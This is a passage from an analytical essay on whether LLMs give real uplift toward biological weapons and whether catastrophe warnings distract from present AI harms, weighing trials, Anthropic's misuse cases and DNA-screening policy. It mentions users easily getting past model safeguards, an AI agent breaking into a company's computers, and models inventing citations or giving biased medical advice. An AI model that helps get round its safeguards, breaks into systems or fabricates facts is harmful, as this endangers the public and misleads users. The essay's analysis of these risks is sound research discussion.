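Rodriguez and colleagues found otherwise in the notebooks. Many of the 56 had asked for several items, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four combined the right materials in the wrong way. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of that group, compared with 20% of all 60.

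If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who got a good plan out of an LLM may also have been more careful in the laboratory. These figures also cover only the LLM group, so they don't show how far ahead of the internet group better advice would have put it. Still, bad advice clearly explains part of the failure, and software companies can fix bad advice faster than people can learn laboratory skills.

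Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research organization (2026) found that recent models have improved mainly on difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. Both findings make the 2025 trial a poor guide to current models, though neither shows that a novice using a current model would succeed in a laboratory.

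A new trial would help, but such trials are slow to run. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. By the time researchers publish the results, companies have usually released better models.

### Why novices did much better on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a far more alarming result for work done entirely on computers in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and reported that those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

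The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%. This is still a large improvement, and it supports Götting's point that people with internet access won't necessarily find the answer there. Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted, though the experts had worked without LLMs and under tighter time limits.

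One exception fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rather well. Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, and the LLM group did no better than the other group. They suspect that providing the paper removed the LLM group's advantage, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that problem. LLMs may help most when the hard part is finding the right source.

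This study and the laboratory trial measured different things. Newer AI can't explain the gap between their results, because both used mostly the same generation of models. An LLM may supply the answer to a question on a screen, and LLMs working alone often outscored the novices using them. In a laboratory, the person also has to recognize that an answer is wrong, carry out the right one by hand, and do so many times in a row. An LLM can therefore make someone much better at answering questions but only a little better at finishing the work. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the effect on physical laboratory work an open question.

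The study also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's low opinion of refusals. Almost 90% of participants with LLMs did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

### People who already have some training

Both studies tested novices, who may be the wrong people to worry about. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more concerned about sophisticated attackers. A resentful virologist with a doctorate can ask precise questions, recognize errors in the answers and do the lab work. Hong and colleagues suggest that expertise may explain why AI seems to help trained researchers more than it helped the novices in their study.

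This is a serious gap in the evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since a small effect on beginners is a poor guide to the effect on a graduate student. But trained people also need less help. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, and biological attacks remain extremely rare, so lack of motive must explain much of that rarity. AI would add most to the danger from people in between, who have some training and want to kill but can't quite manage it alone, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

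The need for tacit knowledge may also protect people less than skeptics suppose. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object to using one term for everything from handling equipment to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while expert troubleshooting takes years to learn. About 7,500 students a year, some of them still in high school, enter a competition to engineer biological systems. Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgment is a barrier, but argue that some dangerous work requires only basic skills.

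In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet about 94% of all participants had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory. Jia and colleagues are persuasive about the individual skills, but the trial suggests that combining them is much harder. An attacker could, however, spend more than eight weeks trying.

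### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which trained scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. In one, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic banned the accounts and said no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

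The cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody can tell from the cases whether the work was connected to a state weapons program. Some of the scientists had hidden their identities or locations. That might be a sign of secret weapons work, but Koblentz pointed out that scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable may just want the best tools.

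The cases also do not measure uplift, because nobody knows what these scientists would have achieved without Claude. They do show that trained people want AI's help with sensitive research, which the trials of novices could not show.

Anthropic says a skilled user's requests can each look harmless, and that the warning signs may appear only when investigators read them together. Narayanan and Kapoor argued something very similar in 2024. But one investigation began because an automatic filter had blocked a request, so the defenses around the model hindered amateurs and also alerted people who could look at the context.

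Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user carry out dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

### Screening DNA orders

Narayanan and Kapoor now name biorisk among the specific risks that need investment in defenses. Among defenses that apply at a later stage, experts most often mention screening DNA orders. Laboratories buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check whether an order matches something dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason for it. This check doesn't require anyone to guess why someone asked a general question about biology.

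American screening rules are still incomplete. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy as a real improvement. Suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. A federal agency will test the screening systems, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

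The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but it doesn't require them to, and those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also revise the policy. Congress could close the gap in coverage by passing the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, or a similar House bill. Neither had become law as of mid-November.

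Narayanan and Kapoor are right that screening would protect people from attackers who never use a chatbot, but it can't do so where it isn't required. That weakens the case for worrying less about models because of later defenses. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a single estimate for screening and stronger model safeguards combined, so the survey doesn't support relying on screening alone.

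## The claim that catastrophe talk distracts from present harms

AI ethics scholars think that harms such as wrongful arrests caused by face-recognition errors get too little attention, and they partly blame the warnings of catastrophe. Safeguards against catastrophe, such as screening DNA orders, do nothing for people who are wrongly arrested.

Their best-known statement of the argument dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them,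 according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

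People often conflate four claims: that AI lacks the abilities the warnings assume, that catastrophe talk uses up limited attention, that it serves AI companies, and that the worry comes from an ideology that discounts people living now. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

### AI as a parlor trick

Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, first published in 2023, that language models do not understand text, let alone reason. They compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer questions at random, and argued that users supply the meaning. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they call the technology behind chatbots a parlor trick. Bender said in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near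 reality* (2026) that by AI, companies mean "venture capitalists, please give us money."

Some of this was reasonable in 2023. OpenAI had said that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, and Hanna and Bender objected that nobody could check this, because the company would not describe the data. But an AI system can't have copied the 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because the conjecture was still open, and anyone can run the computer-checked version of the proof. Whether the system understands its proof is an interesting question, but understanding matters much less to a company whose computers an AI agent has broken into.

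Of the four claims, only this one bears directly on how likely a catastrophe is, and it has aged the worst.

### Longtermism and TESCREAL

*Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* reported that the 2023 reply also called longtermism a "dangerous ideology." Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Because many more people may live in the future than are alive today, a longtermist can value a tiny reduction in extinction risk above a large benefit to people who are poor now.

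In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that longtermist reasoning could justify sacrificing the rights of living people to prevent a predicted disaster. They note that William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that the view favors moving resources away from problems such as global poverty. They add that if AI kills everyone, the people who are never born as a result have not been wronged.

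In 2023, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the term TESCREAL for what they treat as one overlapping bundle of ideologies. DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres describes transhumanism, the wish to enhance human beings with technology, as the backbone of the bundle, and says longtermism binds the themes of the others into a single worldview. Gebru and Torres use the bundle mainly to explain why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all, and they link that ambition to eugenics.

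Torres thinks the same people created both the race to build AGI and the panic about it. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres said that they promoted AGI as humanity's savior, billionaires funded it, and "suddenly they're freaking out that progress is moving too quickly."

Critics of the "TESCREAL" label doubt that it explains much. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the term is informative. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports a common complaint among people who work on AI safety that it conflates distinct ideas.

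Fear of mass death doesn't depend on longtermism, so Gebru and Torres could be right about the history without refuting the warnings. Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate was for the next decade, so most of the victims would be people alive today. The same is true of an engineered epidemic in 2028. Someone who gives no weight to future generations still has reason to care about both. The ideology claim works better against someone who would spend heavily to prevent a one-in-a-billion risk for the sake of trillions of people not yet born.

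### The harms they want people to look at

Hanna and Bender's list includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. Their essay gives no figures, but researchers have measured some of these problems.

One of those researchers, Gebru, worked with Joy Buolamwini on *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study showed that a product can fail one group badly even when its average accuracy looks respectable, though these are old systems and guessing gender is a different task from identifying a suspect.

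In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program used patients' past medical costs to estimate how sick they were. Because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program ranked Black patients too low. Correcting the error would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

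Newer systems have problems too. Jecker and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. They also mention a lawyer whom a US court fined $5,000 for filing a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT invented.

Some present harms may be deadly. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept), writes that the debate over apocalypse leads people to ignore "AI war machines," among other things. If software helps an army choose whom to bomb, AI may already be contributing to deaths. These deaths are hard to count because we would need to know whom the army would have killed without the software. Military AI is also hard to classify as only a present harm or only a future catastrophe, since an army could use today's targeting software in a much larger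 war.

Lennard's September 2026 article shows how the argument has changed since 2023. She wrote it after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had urged a slowdown in AI development. She considers whether they are just trying to attract investment, but argues that, whatever they believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms. She finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centers was growing across party lines and schools were starting to ban AI from classrooms.

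### Does the talk use up attention?

The idea that one worry crowds out another is plausible and partly testable. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They showed participants five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and showed a control group no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated various outcomes, including how likely AI was to cause them and how much they would matter.

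Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance.

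This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about biased software. But participants can give every risk a high rating, whereas editors have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they do not show whether catastrophe talk diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention from present harms.

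An analysis from late 2023 examined whether the extinction warnings widely reported that spring had crowded out concern about present harms. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, found little sign that they had. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive." Google searches for AI ethics scholars and their organizations held steady or rose, and their Twitter followings grew at least as fast as before. Ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, and DAIR was among the groups that received major grants that year.

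There were exceptions. In a simple statistical model, interest in AI and copyright fell when interest in existential risk rose. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with matters such as democracy and civil rights. The organizers said existing national and international efforts were better suited to the other harms. The author regarded each kind of evidence as weak on its own, which seems right, because search volumes and follower counts are poor measures of influence and foundations can take months to change direction.

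All of this evidence also predates the much louder warnings of 2026. A better test would count the hours that legislators and their staff spend on each subject, and track research budgets from 2025 onward. It would need to establish where any new attention came from, because a hearing on rogue AI might replace one on wage theft by algorithm or one on farm subsidies. Such a hearing might also make legislators more willing to regulate AI in general.

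Catastrophe talk may also hold less of the public's attention than its critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern more. Lennard's own examples fit this pattern, since people were campaigning against data centers and classroom AI after three years of hearing about extinction.

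Even if every article about catastrophe displaced one about a wrongful arrest, that would not be evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. A city's earthquake planning may take money from road repairs, but the condition of the roads has no bearing on the chance of an earthquake. To decide how much attention the earthquake deserves, people need some idea of how likely it is and how many it would kill. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial against doomsday talk, sums up the view that the bigger the possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously.

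The distraction claim implicitly depends on the claim about AI's abilities. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* identifies the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as arguably the main disagreement between the two camps. If that likelihood is negligible, almost any time spent on it is wasted, but if it is 1%, some of the time is well spent, even if other worthy causes get less attention.

The claim is also compatible with taking some warnings of catastrophe seriously. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes the limited-attention argument at length, but accepts that "massive death" from the misuse of AI is a real possibility. Jecker and colleagues want people to take existential risk seriously alongside other problems. Neither gives a reason to ignore Dario Amodei's warning about bioweapons.

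### Do the warnings serve the companies?

The company-interest claim has two versions. In the first, the warnings are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and that appeals to investors. DAIR's Dylan Baker called the industry's 2023 statement on extinction "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives an example from the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's description of the model's training and failures. The card included a frightening story about the model's behavior but left out the prompts and interventions that humans had contributed.

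In the other version of the claim, the warnings influence regulation. Hanna and Bender point to the summer of 2023, when AI executives met Biden and made voluntary commitments. They call the commitments toothless and say they hinted at apocalyptic threats when they should have addressed real ones. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the companies with cigarette makers, who in 1953 responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks.

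The comparison is weak in one respect, because cigarette makers spent decades denying that their product killed people, while an executive who says in public that a product might kill everyone helps regulators and lawyers who want to sue. LeCun, who also thinks the warnings are wrong, calls them terrible marketing. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, though a few days of share prices are weak evidence either way.

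In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. This report is harder to explain as advertising, because a company earns no direct customer revenue from a model it withholds, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

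A critic could answer that calling a model too dangerous to sell is the most flattering way to describe it. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats that announcement as part of a familiar pattern that holds off regulators. Employees may also own shares. But if releasing a model with a warning and withholding it both count as marketing, no behavior could count against the theory that the warnings are marketing. The version about regulation is easier to test, because people can compare the rules that companies praise in public with the ones they lobby against.

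The companies do have a conflict of interest, and Jecker and colleagues are right that executives should not lead the ethical debate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing." It also points out that the labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they may know something others don't.

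Having something to gain from a warning makes a person's testimony less reliable, but the warning should still be checked. The motive matters most when testimony is the only evidence, as with Coxon's posts. It matters less for the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened regardless of what OpenAI stood to gain from talking about it. Skeptics have interests too. LeCun's company, for example, is building a rival to LLMs.

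### Watters's objection to "normal"

These scholars share Narayanan and Kapoor's skepticism about superintelligence, but *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) shows why they are uneasy allies. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that "doomers" exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she notes that the pair called much of AI "snake oil" in their 2024 book and "normal" a year later. She asks what changed, and doubts that AI now works as advertised.

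Watters's deeper objection is to the word "normal." Narayanan and Kapoor don't use it to mean that AI is harmless, but Watters thinks it makes AI sound like the next step in a kind of progress that nobody chose and nobody can stop. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in postwar America while engineers presented it as neutral progress. Narayanan and Kapoor see the main task as making society resilient as AI spreads, whereas Watters wants people to ask who decided that it should spread and to remember that they can refuse it.
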